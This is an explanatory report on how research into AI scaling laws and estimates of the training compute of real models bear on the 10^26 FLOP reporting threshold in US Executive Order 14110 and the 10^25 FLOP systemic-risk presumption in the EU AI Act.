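# How research on AI scaling and training compute shaped the 10^26 and 10^25 FLOP thresholds in US and EU rules

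## Training compute and the two legal thresholds

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. The United States and the European Union have both based rules on it. Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023, required companies to tell the federal government about any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets a lower threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is a model "with systemic risk", and the company behind it takes on extra safety duties.

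By the time the US and EU set their compute thresholds, researchers had spent several years measuring how AI models improve with training compute, and others had been estimating how much compute went into particular models. Whether the legal numbers came directly from that work depends on who read what and when, what the numbers mean, and what legal effect they had.

### Counting operations

Training a model consists mostly of multiplying and adding numbers with a fractional part, which computers store in a format called floating point. Each multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. A FLOP count is a total, like miles travelled, and is easy to confuse in print with FLOP/s, which is a speed measured in operations per second.

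The executive order, which the Federal Register (2023) printed on 1 November 2023, set a threshold of 10^26 operations for models and another of 10^20 operations per second for computing clusters, which are sets of machines wired together in one data centre. A cluster running at exactly that speed would take 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to reach the model threshold. A real training run on such a cluster would take longer, because no cluster runs at its theoretical maximum speed for days.

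The number 10^25 is a 1 followed by 25 zeros. Raising the exponent by one multiplies the number by ten, an increase called an order of magnitude. The EU threshold of 10^25 operations is therefore one order of magnitude below the US threshold of 10^26, or a tenth of it. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations is at five times the EU threshold and half the US one.

Neither threshold includes inference compute, which is the operations a finished model uses to answer requests. As a rough rule, a language model needs about two operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token, or fragment of a word, that it processes. A model with 100 billion parameters would use about 2 × 10^14 operations to process a thousand tokens, so it would have to do that fifty billion times to reach 10^25 operations. Popular models may well do so.

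The EU's count of training compute includes some inference. Under Recital 111, one of the explanatory passages at the start of the AI Act, training compute includes all computation meant to improve the model before deployment, such as the main training run, later fine-tuning, and "synthetic data generation". Generating synthetic data means running a model to write text on which a model will then train, which is ordinarily considered inference. Section 4.2(b) of the US order has no comparable list, but it counts integer operations as well as floating-point ones, while the European text leaves out integer operations.

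### What the US order required

Section 4.2 of the order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. Biden gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start collecting reports from companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, "potential dual-use foundation models".

The order defined a dual-use foundation model as one trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters and uses across many contexts. The model also had to perform well, or be easily modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples were helping non-experts make or acquire chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control.

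Companies could dispute whether a model fitted that description, so Section 4.2(b) set a numerical threshold. It directed the Secretary to define "the set of technical conditions" that would trigger reporting and to update them regularly. Until the Secretary did so, reporting applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The 10^26 threshold was therefore interim, and the Secretary could replace it without going back to the president or Congress.

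A company above the threshold had to report its current and planned training activities and how it protected them against sophisticated attackers. It also had to report who owned and held the model's weights (the learned parameters, which are enough to copy the model) and how it guarded them. It had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model, and describe what it had done in response. Until the government issued guidance on such testing, the reports had to include any tests the company had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication. Owners of computing clusters above 10^20 operations per second had to report the clusters' location and computing power if the machines also met a condition on network speed.

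Crossing the threshold had no other effect under section 4.2(a). A company did not need permission to train or release a model, and the model did not have to meet a safety standard.

The order uses 10^26 again in a passage on foreign customers of American cloud companies. Biden told Commerce to propose rules requiring these companies to report foreigners who trained large models with potential for malicious cyber activity. Until Commerce defined such models, the order covered any model that required more than 10^26 operations and was trained on a cluster of the size described above. The threshold for developers' own reports had no hardware condition.

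On 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified. In September it proposed a permanent system in the Federal Register (2024), with quarterly reports covering the past quarter and plans for the next six months. The bureau said it wanted not only to catch dangerous models but also to learn whether American companies were building models that the defence industry could use, whether those models were reliable and hard to attack, and what hostile states or groups might do with similar ones.

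President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. It had been in force for just under fifteen months. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists it among dozens of Biden's orders and memoranda and gives no separate reason for revoking it.

### What the AI Act presumes

The EU AI Act places duties on every provider of a general-purpose AI model, roughly one that can do a wide range of tasks competently, and heavier duties on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. Under Article 51, a model falls into the heavier class if it has "high impact capabilities", judged with suitable technical tools and benchmarks, or if the European Commission, the EU's executive, decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. A model is presumed to have high impact capabilities when the cumulative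 compute used for its training exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

Recital 111 of the EU AI Act attributes systemic risks to particularly high capabilities and describes training compute as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities". High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed what the most advanced models have shown. This standard changes as models improve, but the compute threshold is a fixed number, so Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. The Commission would do so by delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that does not reopen the law itself.

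The reasons listed for an amendment are algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware, which may call for opposite changes to the threshold. A regulator who wants to catch a given capability should lower it if better methods produce that capability from less compute. But if cheaper hardware lets many more developers past 10^25, a regulator who wants to catch only the most advanced models should raise it. The text allows either change. The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which follows the consolidated law as of 27 July 2026, still has 10^25.

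A provider's first duty on crossing the EU threshold is to notify the European Commission. According to the Commission's *Article 52* page, the notice is due within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will be met. Because developers plan their compute before starting a large training run, this duty can apply before the model exists.

With the notice, the provider may argue that "exceptionally" its model does not present systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. The burden is on the provider, and if the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, the model stays in the systemic-risk class. On a literal reading, the compute figure creates a presumption about the model's capabilities, but the provider has to rebut a conclusion about its risk.

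The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, using the criteria in Annex XIII to the Act. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, counts seven criteria, including the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, benchmark results and the number of users. A provider whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. The Commission must publish a list of the models in the class and keep it current.

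Classification brings the duties in Article 55, on top of those that every general-purpose provider has, such as technical documentation and a copyright policy. As artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* reproduces them, the provider must:

- evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing;
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level;
- track and report serious incidents;
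- keep the model and its physical infrastructure adequately secure against cyberattack.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, with special rules for models already on the market by then (European Commission, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, 2024). For the first year the Commission could not enforce them and relied on what it calls technical compliance dialogues. Since 2 August 2026 it can demand information and access to a model, require measures to reduce risk, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled (European Commission, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*). It can also impose fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the alternative ceiling as €15 million and notes that refusing a request for information can alone draw a fine.

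### How the lines differ

The US rule required companies that trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP to tell the government about their safety work, but let them decide what that work should be. The EU rule, which applies above 10^25 FLOP, requires companies both to do safety work and to report on it.

The two thresholds also work differently. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes the US threshold for general-purpose models as both necessary and sufficient: a model above it had to be reported, and a model below it did not, however dangerous it was. The paper calls the EU threshold sufficient but not necessary, because the Commission can designate a model trained with far less compute. "Sufficient" is slightly too strong, since a provider can try to contest the classification. The difference still matters because the US rule had no other way to catch models that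 its threshold missed, at least until Commerce set new conditions.

When Biden signed the order, public estimates put no released model above the US threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but similar estimates put OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, above the EU threshold of 10^25. Developers mostly kept the true figures secret, so both claims depend on outside estimates. If those estimates are about right, the US threshold would first apply to the next generation of models, while the EU threshold covered models already in use.

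### Dates

The order and the Act overlap less than their usual pairing suggests. The Act's legislative dates come from European Sources Online, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024, according to the European Commission.

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| January 2020 | OpenAI researchers publish scaling laws for language models, formulas relating prediction error to model size, data and training compute |
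| March 2022 | DeepMind researchers publish revised scaling laws, with more data for a given model size |
| 14 June 2023 | European Parliament adopts its negotiating position on the AI Act |
| 30 October 2023 | Biden signs Executive Order 14110, with the 10^26 line |
| 9 December 2023 | Parliament and Council negotiators reach informal agreement on the AI Act |
| 26 January 2024 | US Commerce Department issues its mandatory survey |
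| 13 March and 21 May 2024 | Parliament, then the Council, formally approves the AI Act |
| 1 August 2024 | AI Act enters into force |
| 11 September 2024 | Commerce proposes quarterly reporting |
| 20 January 2025 | Trump revokes Executive Order 14110 |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models begin to apply in the EU |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers over those models begin |

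The American order ended more than six months before the European duties began, so no company ever had to comply with both at once. Biden had signed the order only forty days before the informal deal on the AI Act, so the European negotiators could have known the American number when they settled their own. But the dates alone cannot show whether it influenced them.

### Three links to test

Neither section 4.2 of the order nor Recital 111 cites a scaling paper or a dataset of training compute. The recital gives a reason for using compute, while the order gives only the number. Any claim that research led to the thresholds therefore needs evidence from outside the legal texts, and it involves three causal links.

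Research could have influenced the thresholds in three steps. First, people who proposed compute thresholds before either text existed may have drawn on scaling experiments and estimates of real models' training compute. They could have taken a specific number from that work, or only the general idea that compute tracks capability. Second, the officials and negotiators may have seen these proposals through submissions, meetings, advisers or colleagues who had worked on them. Third, the drafters may have used the research to set the final figure. But even an official who knew the research thoroughly could have taken the figure from a company's suggestion, or from a political compromise over how many firms to cover.

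Dated drafts and published submissions are better evidence for these links than press reports with unnamed sources, and all of these are usually better than a participant's memory two years later. A match between a number in a paper and a number in a law is weak evidence by itself, because drafters who wanted a round power of ten near the training compute of the largest models of 2023 had few choices, mainly 10^25 and 10^26. Two groups working separately could easily have chosen the same one.

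## What scaling experiments showed about compute and capability

By 2023, anyone who wanted to base a rule on training compute could point to two large sets of controlled experiments, one from OpenAI in 2020 and one from DeepMind in 2022. Both teams trained many language models that differed mainly in size and amount of training text, then fitted formulas called scaling laws to the results. These formulas predict a model's test loss, its average error on text it was not trained on. The US and EU cared about capability, meaning what a model can do on concrete tasks, and the link between test loss and capability was much less clear.

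To measure loss, a researcher gives the model a passage and records the probability it assigns to each token that comes next. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, averaged over all the tokens. A loss of 2 means the model typically gave the correct token a probability of e^-2, or about 14%. Better models have lower losses, but no model can reach zero, because nobody can predict every next word.

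### OpenAI's experiments of 2020

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. The training text, taken from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, ranged from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. They also varied the shape of the network, the length of the passages and the number of tokens the model processed between updates.

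Shape barely mattered. Among models with the same number of parameters, very different shapes changed the loss by only a few percent. Loss depended mostly on the number of parameters, the amount of text and the compute, and it fell along a power law in each, so that multiplying the input by a fixed factor always cut the loss by a fixed fraction. For compute, with the model size chosen well for each budget, the law was:

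L(C) = (C_c / C)^0.050

Here L is the loss, C is the compute, and C_c is a constant that depends on how the researchers split text into tokens. Because the exponent is small, ten times the compute cuts the loss by only about 11% (a factor of 10^-0.05). Doubling the compute cuts it by about 3%, and halving the loss would take about a million (2^20) times the compute. Kaplan and colleagues noted these diminishing returns, but they saw no sign of the trend bending at the top of their range and expected larger models to keep improving.

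The top of that range was far below the legal thresholds. Kaplan and colleagues estimated compute as 6 × parameters × tokens, counting two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Their standard run covered about 130 billion tokens, so the largest model would have needed roughly 1.2 × 10^21 operations. The EU threshold is more than 8,000 times that amount, and the US threshold is more than 80,000 times.

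Kaplan and colleagues concluded that their scaling laws must fail at or before about 10^24 operations, give or take a factor of ten. Their recipe added so little text as compute grew that the compute formula would eventually predict a lower loss than the formula for text allowed. On the 2020 evidence alone, 10^25 was therefore at the far end of the region where they expected a breakdown, and 10^26 was beyond it.

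Two people who later shaped AI policy knew this research at first hand. Dario Amodei, now chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, guided the project, and the paper's acknowledgements thank Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic with him.

### DeepMind's correction

The OpenAI paper also recommended that developers with ten times the compute make their models 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. Developers scaled their models in a similar way. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and a model from Microsoft and NVIDIA had 530 billion, but each was trained on roughly 300 billion tokens.

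Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, went back to the question of how to split a fixed budget between size and text. They trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and estimated the best split in three ways:

- They trained models of fixed sizes for different lengths of time and recorded which size had the lowest loss at each level of compute.
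- They set nine budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^21 operations, trained models of many sizes within each, and found the size with the lowest loss.
- They fitted one formula to the final losses of all these runs.

The formula, with N for parameters and D for tokens, was:

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The 1.69 is an estimate of how unpredictable the text itself is, which no model can reduce. The middle term is the penalty for having too few parameters, and the last is the penalty for too little training.

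All three methods indicated that model size and training text should grow at about the same rate. The best model size grew in proportion to compute raised to the power of 0.50, 0.49 or 0.46, depending on the method, compared with 0.73 in the OpenAI paper. Ten times the compute therefore calls for about three times the parameters and three times the text.

Hoffmann and colleagues traced much of the difference to the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually over a run. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every model and recorded losses partway through training, when the learning rate was still high. Those losses were higher than in runs designed to stop at that point, which distorted the comparison between larger models and longer training. Kaplan's models were also smaller, many under 100 million parameters, and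 Hoffmann's team found that the trend curves slightly as models grow.

DeepMind then tested its advice by training a model called Chinchilla with about the same compute as Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters (70 billion) and more than four times the text (1.4 trillion tokens). On MMLU, a set of exam-style multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects and worse in four. On 62 tasks from BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models, Chinchilla averaged 65.1% and Gopher 54.4%.

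For a regulator, this result is a good argument for counting compute instead of parameters, because a rule based on parameters would have ranked the weaker model four times higher. But both models used about the same compute, roughly 6 × 10^23 operations, so a rule based on compute would have treated them as equals even though one was clearly more capable.

### What the thresholds mean in model size

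DeepMind's results led to a rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per parameter. For a model with N parameters, training compute is then C = 6 × N × 20N = 120N², so the best model size for a given compute budget is N = √(C/120). The table gives this size for both thresholds and the loss predicted by DeepMind's fitted formula, with Chinchilla for comparison.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Predicted loss |
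| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 × 10^23 (Chinchilla) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.94 |
| 10^25 (EU threshold) | about 290 billion | about 5.8 trillion | 1.85 |
| 10^26 (US threshold) | about 910 billion | about 18 trillion | 1.80 |

Under the OpenAI formula, the best model for 10^25 operations would be very different, with nearly four trillion parameters and only about 430 billion tokens of training text.

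Both legal numbers appear in the DeepMind paper. Hoffmann and colleagues wrote that a 280-billion-parameter model is the best choice for a training budget of about 10^25 operations, and that a trillion-parameter model is unlikely to be the best choice for a budget below 10^26. They were giving advice on how to spend a training budget and made no claim about risk. The match doesn't show that the thresholds came from this paper, because the researchers and the lawmakers both used round powers of ten.

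The sizes in the table are also approximate. The fitted formula for the best allocation gives 280 billion parameters only at about 3.5 × 10^25 operations. The paper reports a very narrow uncertainty range for that fit, but a later replication attempt, *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), disputed its confidence intervals. The 20-token rule only minimises training loss for a fixed training budget, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains. A developer who expects heavy use may prefer a smaller model with much more training, because it is cheaper to run. A 70-billion-parameter model would reach 10^25 operations after about 24 trillion tokens, or about 340 per parameter.

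Moving from the EU threshold to the US one lowers the loss predicted by the DeepMind formula by about 2.5%, much less than the 11% predicted by Kaplan's law. The DeepMind formula has a floor of 1.69, while Kaplan's has none. The part of the loss above the floor falls by 29%, and the typical probability the model gives to the correct next token rises from 15.7% to 16.5%. The changes in total loss, loss above the floor and token probability all describe the same improvement, and an official can't use any of them to tell whether the larger model could help someone write a computer virus.

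### Abilities that seemed to appear suddenly

Kaplan and colleagues had warned about this in 2020. They wrote that the smooth fall in loss "may hide seemingly qualitative changes in capability".

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected examples of such changes. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could predict it by extending the trend from the small ones. On a graph, performance stays close to random guessing over a long range of compute and then rises well above it. The survey lists the compute at which each ability first appeared, including these:

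| Ability | Training compute (FLOP) | Model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adding 8-digit numbers while writing out the steps | 8.9 × 10^19 | LaMDA, 40 million parameters |
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | 2.3 × 10^22 | GPT-3, 13 billion |
| Solving maths word problems better by reasoning in steps | 1.3 × 10^23 | LaMDA, 68 billion |
| Beating chance on MMLU's 57 subjects | 3.1 × 10^23 | GPT-3, 175 billion |
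| Answering trick questions truthfully (TruthfulQA) | 5.0 × 10^23 | Gopher, 280 billion |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | 2.5 × 10^24 | PaLM, 540 billion |

GPT-3 failed the word-meaning test, the last ability in the table, even at its largest size. Its developers suggested that the model's design might be the cause, but Google's PaLM later passed the test with a broadly similar design and about eight times the compute. A regulator could reasonably worry that a dangerous ability might appear the same way, in the next model after a series of harmless ones.

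The amount of compute at which an ability appears varies between models, as Wei and colleagues stressed. Three-digit arithmetic appeared in GPT-3 at about 2 × 10^22 training operations, but in Google's LaMDA only at about 10^23. On 14 BIG-bench tasks, a version of PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat random guessing while LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not, although the PaLM model had used less compute. Wei and colleagues thought better training data and design changes might explain this, but nobody had run the expensive experiments needed to separate these causes. Training models to follow instructions seemed at first to help only those with at least 68 billion parameters, but another team soon got the same behaviour from a model with 11 billion.

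### The "mirage" reply

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of the sudden jumps in ability come from how researchers score answers. Many tests give credit only for a fully correct answer, so a model can improve steadily for a long time without its score rising.

Scoring only whole answers can make gradual improvement look like a leap. Suppose three models, each larger than the last, get 1%, 8% and 80% of three-digit additions right. If each answer has three digits and a model gets each digit right independently with probability p, the whole answer is correct with probability p³. The three scores then correspond to values of p of about 22%, 43% and 93%, a much steadier rise. Quanta Magazine reported that Schaeffer's team found this kind of gradual improvement when they scored the digits of addition problems with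 a finer measure.

Wei and colleagues had considered whether scoring methods made gradual improvement look like sudden jumps. They rescored six BIG-bench tasks using the loss on the correct answer and found that small models were improving even while their original scores stayed near random. But they thought scoring could be only part of the explanation, because some jumps also occurred on classification tasks, where answers can't be partly correct.

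Schaeffer told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that "the mirage of emergent abilities only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". His paper was more careful. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), he and his co-authors accepted that some real discontinuities might exist and encouraged researchers to look for them inside the models.

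Even if the mirage argument is right, it may not reassure regulators much, because all-or-nothing measures are often the ones that matter. Attack code either breaks into a system or does not, and one bad step can make a 20-step procedure fail. If a model's success rate on each step rises smoothly from 90% to 99%, and the steps are independent, its chance of completing all 20 rises from 12% to 82%. A researcher tracking single steps could have forecast this, but only by knowing how many steps the task has and how reliable each must be. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) similarly argues that what a metric shows about mastery of the task matters, as well as its mathematical form.

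Some later experiments found sudden improvements that appeared on more than one metric. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports tests of models saved at many points during training, using MMLU and a Chinese counterpart. Each saved model was scored on accuracy, the probability it gave to the correct answer, and a measure of squared error. On all three, performance began to improve sharply once training loss fell below a certain level. If that is right, the improvement depends on reaching that level of loss, which a developer with better methods could do with less compute.

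In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), researchers trained the same kind of addition model repeatedly from different random starting points. The results fell into two clusters, even under a continuous score, the highest loss on any one token of the answer. Two runs with the same budget and recipe can therefore differ in whether the model learns an ability. These models were trained for a narrow task, so it is unclear how far the result applies to the largest general models.

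*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps in behaviour but not all of them. According to the review, it is still unknown which jumps reflect real changes inside a model.

### Tasks on which larger models did worse

Capability on some tasks can also fall as compute rises. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie et al., 2023) presents 11 datasets, collected through a public contest with prize money, on which larger language models perform worse. The paper suggests four causes. Larger models may repeat memorised text instead of following the prompt, imitate undesirable patterns in their training data, solve an easier task hidden inside the real one, or follow correct but misleading examples in the prompt.

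*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reported that when the 11 tasks were tried on larger models, performance on six of them fell and then rose again. With one worked example in the prompt, the trend on each of the 11 tasks became either U-shaped or flat.

On the TruthfulQA benchmark, larger GPT-3 models were more likely to repeat common human falsehoods. Gopher later beat chance on a multiple-choice version of the test, but only at its largest size. Chinchilla, trained with the same compute as Gopher, answered 43.6% of the questions correctly without examples in the prompt, against Gopher's 29.5%. A forecast based only on the GPT-3 results would have wrongly predicted that truthfulness would keep falling with scale.

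Inverse scaling, in which larger models do worse than smaller ones, still occurs on some problems. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), a preprint, reports it on 3.9% to 11.3% of problems, depending on the benchmark. The reported effect on those problems is very large, but some of it is probably chance because the researchers selected the problems based on their results. Even if the figure is taken at face value, the larger models did at least as well on about nine problems in ten.

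### Averages and single tasks

In *Operationalising the definition of highly capable AI*, Bas used this research to argue to EU policymakers that training compute could identify the most capable models. He worked at the Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, an organisation that studies global catastrophic risks, and wrote the note soon after Biden signed the executive order, while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act. He reproduced a graph from a 2023 study by Owen and described a "strong correlation" between training compute and performance. He also cited Owen's finding that performance on some individual tasks relates less well to compute, and McKenzie and colleagues on tasks on which larger models do worse.

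Average performance can rise fairly smoothly with compute even when nobody can say in advance when a particular task will flip from failure to success. If a hundred tasks flip at different levels of compute, scattered over a wide range, only a few flip at a time. Not every average rises this smoothly. Wei and colleagues found that models trained with less than about 10^22 operations did no better than guessing on MMLU, even though it combines 57 subjects.

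*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) still describes scaling laws for loss as well established and the evidence on specific capabilities as less conclusive. Both legal texts, however, address specific capabilities. The US order named weapons, cyberattacks and escape from human control. A good correlation between compute and average benchmark scores supports the claim that models above a threshold are generally stronger, but it is much weaker evidence of whether a particular model can do one of those things.

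### Why the experiments do not yield a number

A developer who keeps the same recipe and data but multiplies the compute will almost certainly get a lower loss, and probably a model that does better on most tasks. This is the firmest conclusion a regulator can draw from these experiments, and it applies to models of the same kind. Comparisons between developers are weaker because different recipes can turn the same compute into quite different models, as with Chinchilla and Gopher.

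The experiments could not show how much compute makes a model dangerous, partly because the researchers were not measuring danger. Kaplan and colleagues measured loss. Hoffmann and colleagues also used exam questions, reading comprehension and common-sense puzzles, and their main tests for harm covered gender bias and toxic language. They found almost no difference in toxic language between Chinchilla and Gopher. Wei and colleagues discussed "emergent risks", such as hidden vulnerabilities, inadvertent deception and harmful content, but described them as behaviours that might exist only in future models.

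The abilities surveyed by Wei and colleagues give no natural threshold. They appeared at anywhere from 8.9 × 10^19 to 2.5 × 10^24 training operations, a range of about 28,000 times. The upper end is the compute used to train the largest PaLM model, which was the largest model in the survey. The EU threshold is four times higher and the US one forty times higher, so nobody could have used this evidence to predict what a model at either level would be able to do. Even the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models failed at dozens of BIG-bench tasks, which Wei and colleagues considered prime candidates for the next abilities to emerge.

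That uncertainty can itself be a reason for a threshold. If new abilities sometimes appear without warning as models grow, governments have reason to look closely at any model larger than those already tested. Several policy papers from 2023 argued along these lines. Setting a threshold on this basis requires only an estimate of how much compute the largest existing models used, not a scaling law.

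## How researchers estimated the training compute of real models

A lawmaker who wanted a threshold near the largest existing models needed to know how much compute was used to train GPT-4 and its rivals, but the companies that built them seldom published that figure. Outside researchers estimated it from whatever a company had disclosed, such as the model's size, the number of chips or the length of the training run. OpenAI published a small set of such estimates in 2018. Another group published a larger set in 2022, which grew into the database that the research group Epoch AI now maintains.

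### OpenAI's trend of 2018

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) claimed that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing more than 300,000-fold. Doubling every two years, the pace of Moore's law, would have increased it only sevenfold. Dario Amodei, who later guided OpenAI's scaling-law project, wrote the analysis with Danny Hernandez.

A fuller version, OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, gives the selection rule. A system had to be relatively well known and to have used a lot of compute for its time, and its developers had to have released enough detail for an estimate. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) reports that OpenAI included fifteen systems. They ran from AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, to the game-playing programs that DeepMind built in 2017. Because OpenAI picked systems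 for being large, its trend describes the projects that used the most compute each year. That may suit a regulator interested in the biggest models, but it makes the growth rate depend on a handful of projects.

OpenAI tracked compute because it is easier to quantify than data or algorithms. It chose compute per model as "the number most likely to correlate to how powerful our best models are". Both legal thresholds also use a model's training compute as a proxy for its capability, but OpenAI did not propose a threshold. In the 2018 text, OpenAI urged early work on safety and malicious use. In a 2019 addendum, Jack Clark and his co-writers suggested more public funding for academic AI research.

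The trend soon broke. In *Interpreting AI compute trends* (July 2018), Carey argued that experiments growing at that rate would quickly become unaffordable. A 2021 analysis by Alex Lyzhov, summarised by Sevilla and colleagues, found that GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, needed only 1.5 times the compute of AlphaGo Zero, the largest model of 2017. Doubling every 3.4 months would have increased compute more than 400-fold even over two and a half years.

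### Counting operations

OpenAI used two methods, and later researchers have kept both. One starts from the model's design and training data. For a language model, researchers can use the same formula as Kaplan and colleagues, 6 × parameters × tokens. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and about 300 billion training tokens, so the calculation is:

6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11) ≈ 3.15 × 10^23

That is about a thirtieth of the EU threshold. For models that use only part of their network for any given token, Epoch AI's *Estimation* advises counting only the active part.

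When a developer publishes all the inputs, separate estimates of training compute agree closely. The 2017 paper *Attention Is All You Need* introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. OpenAI estimated that training the paper's model took about 7.7 × 10^18 operations, and Epoch's worked example gives 7.0 × 10^18. Both estimates relied on that paper, so their agreement mostly confirms the arithmetic.

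### Counting chip time

The other method needs no knowledge of the model. A researcher multiplies together the number of chips the developer used, each chip's peak speed, the fraction of that speed the chips achieved (called utilisation), and the training time in seconds.

AlexNet's developers reported training it on two graphics chips for five to six days. Each chip had a peak speed of 1.58 × 10^12 operations per second, and OpenAI assumed 33% utilisation, which gives a total of about 5 × 10^17 operations. OpenAI got almost the same answer by counting operations. The table compares the two methods on models with enough published detail for both. The first four comparisons are OpenAI's, and the last is from Epoch AI's *Records*.

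| Model | Counting operations (FLOP) | Chip time (FLOP) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet (images) | 4.7 × 10^17 | 5.0 × 10^17 |
| VGG (images) | 8.5 × 10^18 | 1.0 × 10^19 |
| Deep Speech 2 (speech) | 2.6 × 10^19 | 2.1 × 10^19 |
| Neural Architecture Search (automated design of networks) | 1.9 × 10^21 | 2.8 × 10^21 |
| Llama 2 70B (language) | 8.4 × 10^23 | 7.7 × 10^23 |

The estimates never differ by more than a factor of 1.5. The least reliable input is utilisation, the fraction of peak speed that goes into useful training, because developers rarely report it. Epoch's records cover 3,731 models but give utilisation for only 63. For the rest, researchers have to assume a value, and Epoch considers 30% to 50% typical for large runs. Meta's figures for Llama 2 70B give 5.8 × 10^23 operations at 30% utilisation and 9.7 × 10^23 at 50%.

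OpenAI aimed for estimates within a factor of two or three of the true value. Sevilla and colleagues expected most of their estimates to be accurate within a factor of about two, judging from cases where they could try both methods. Using both methods requires a well-documented model, so the error is probably larger for a model whose developer disclosed nothing.

### The 2022 dataset

Sevilla and colleagues assembled 123 "milestone" systems published between 1952 and 2022, compared with OpenAI's 15. Each had to include a learning component, show experimental results and advance the state of the art. It also had to meet at least one test of notability: more than 1,000 citations, historical importance, an important advance in performance, or deployment in a notable setting. Models from 2020 onward, which are the closest in training compute to the later legal thresholds, were too new for most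 of these tests, so the researchers used their own judgement.

They found three growth rates:

| Period and group | Models | Doubling time | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1952 to 2010, all models | 19 | 21.3 months | 17.0 to 29.3 |
| 2010 to 2022, regular-scale models | 72 | 5.7 months | 4.3 to 9.0 |
| Late 2015 to 2022, large-scale models | 16 | 9.9 months | 7.7 to 17.1 |

The large-scale group began with AlphaGo, DeepMind's first major Go program, and its models used at least about a hundred times more compute than others of the time. The researchers picked the group's members by eye and then chose a statistical cut-off that matched their choice. They said they were not confident in the distinction and named 13 models that could reasonably go on either side. In one version of the analysis, loosening the cut-off only changed the doubling time of the group's training compute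 from 10.3 to 11.6 months.

The 2022 results differ greatly from OpenAI's estimate of a 3.4-month doubling time, mostly because they cover a different period. When Sevilla and colleagues used only their models from September 2012 to December 2017, they got 3.7 months. They preferred to explain the later slowdown as the result of OpenAI mixing two separate trends, though they allowed that a single trend might have slowed. They also listed undisclosed models among the possible reasons for slower compute growth in the largest models.

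A growth rate can be used to estimate roughly when models will reach a threshold. The large-scale trend ended near 8 × 10^23 operations in early 2022. If compute had kept doubling every ten months, models would have reached the EU threshold of 10^25 in early 2025 and 10^26 around the end of 2027. Epoch estimates that GPT-4 was already past 10^25 in March 2023, about two years earlier than the trend implied.

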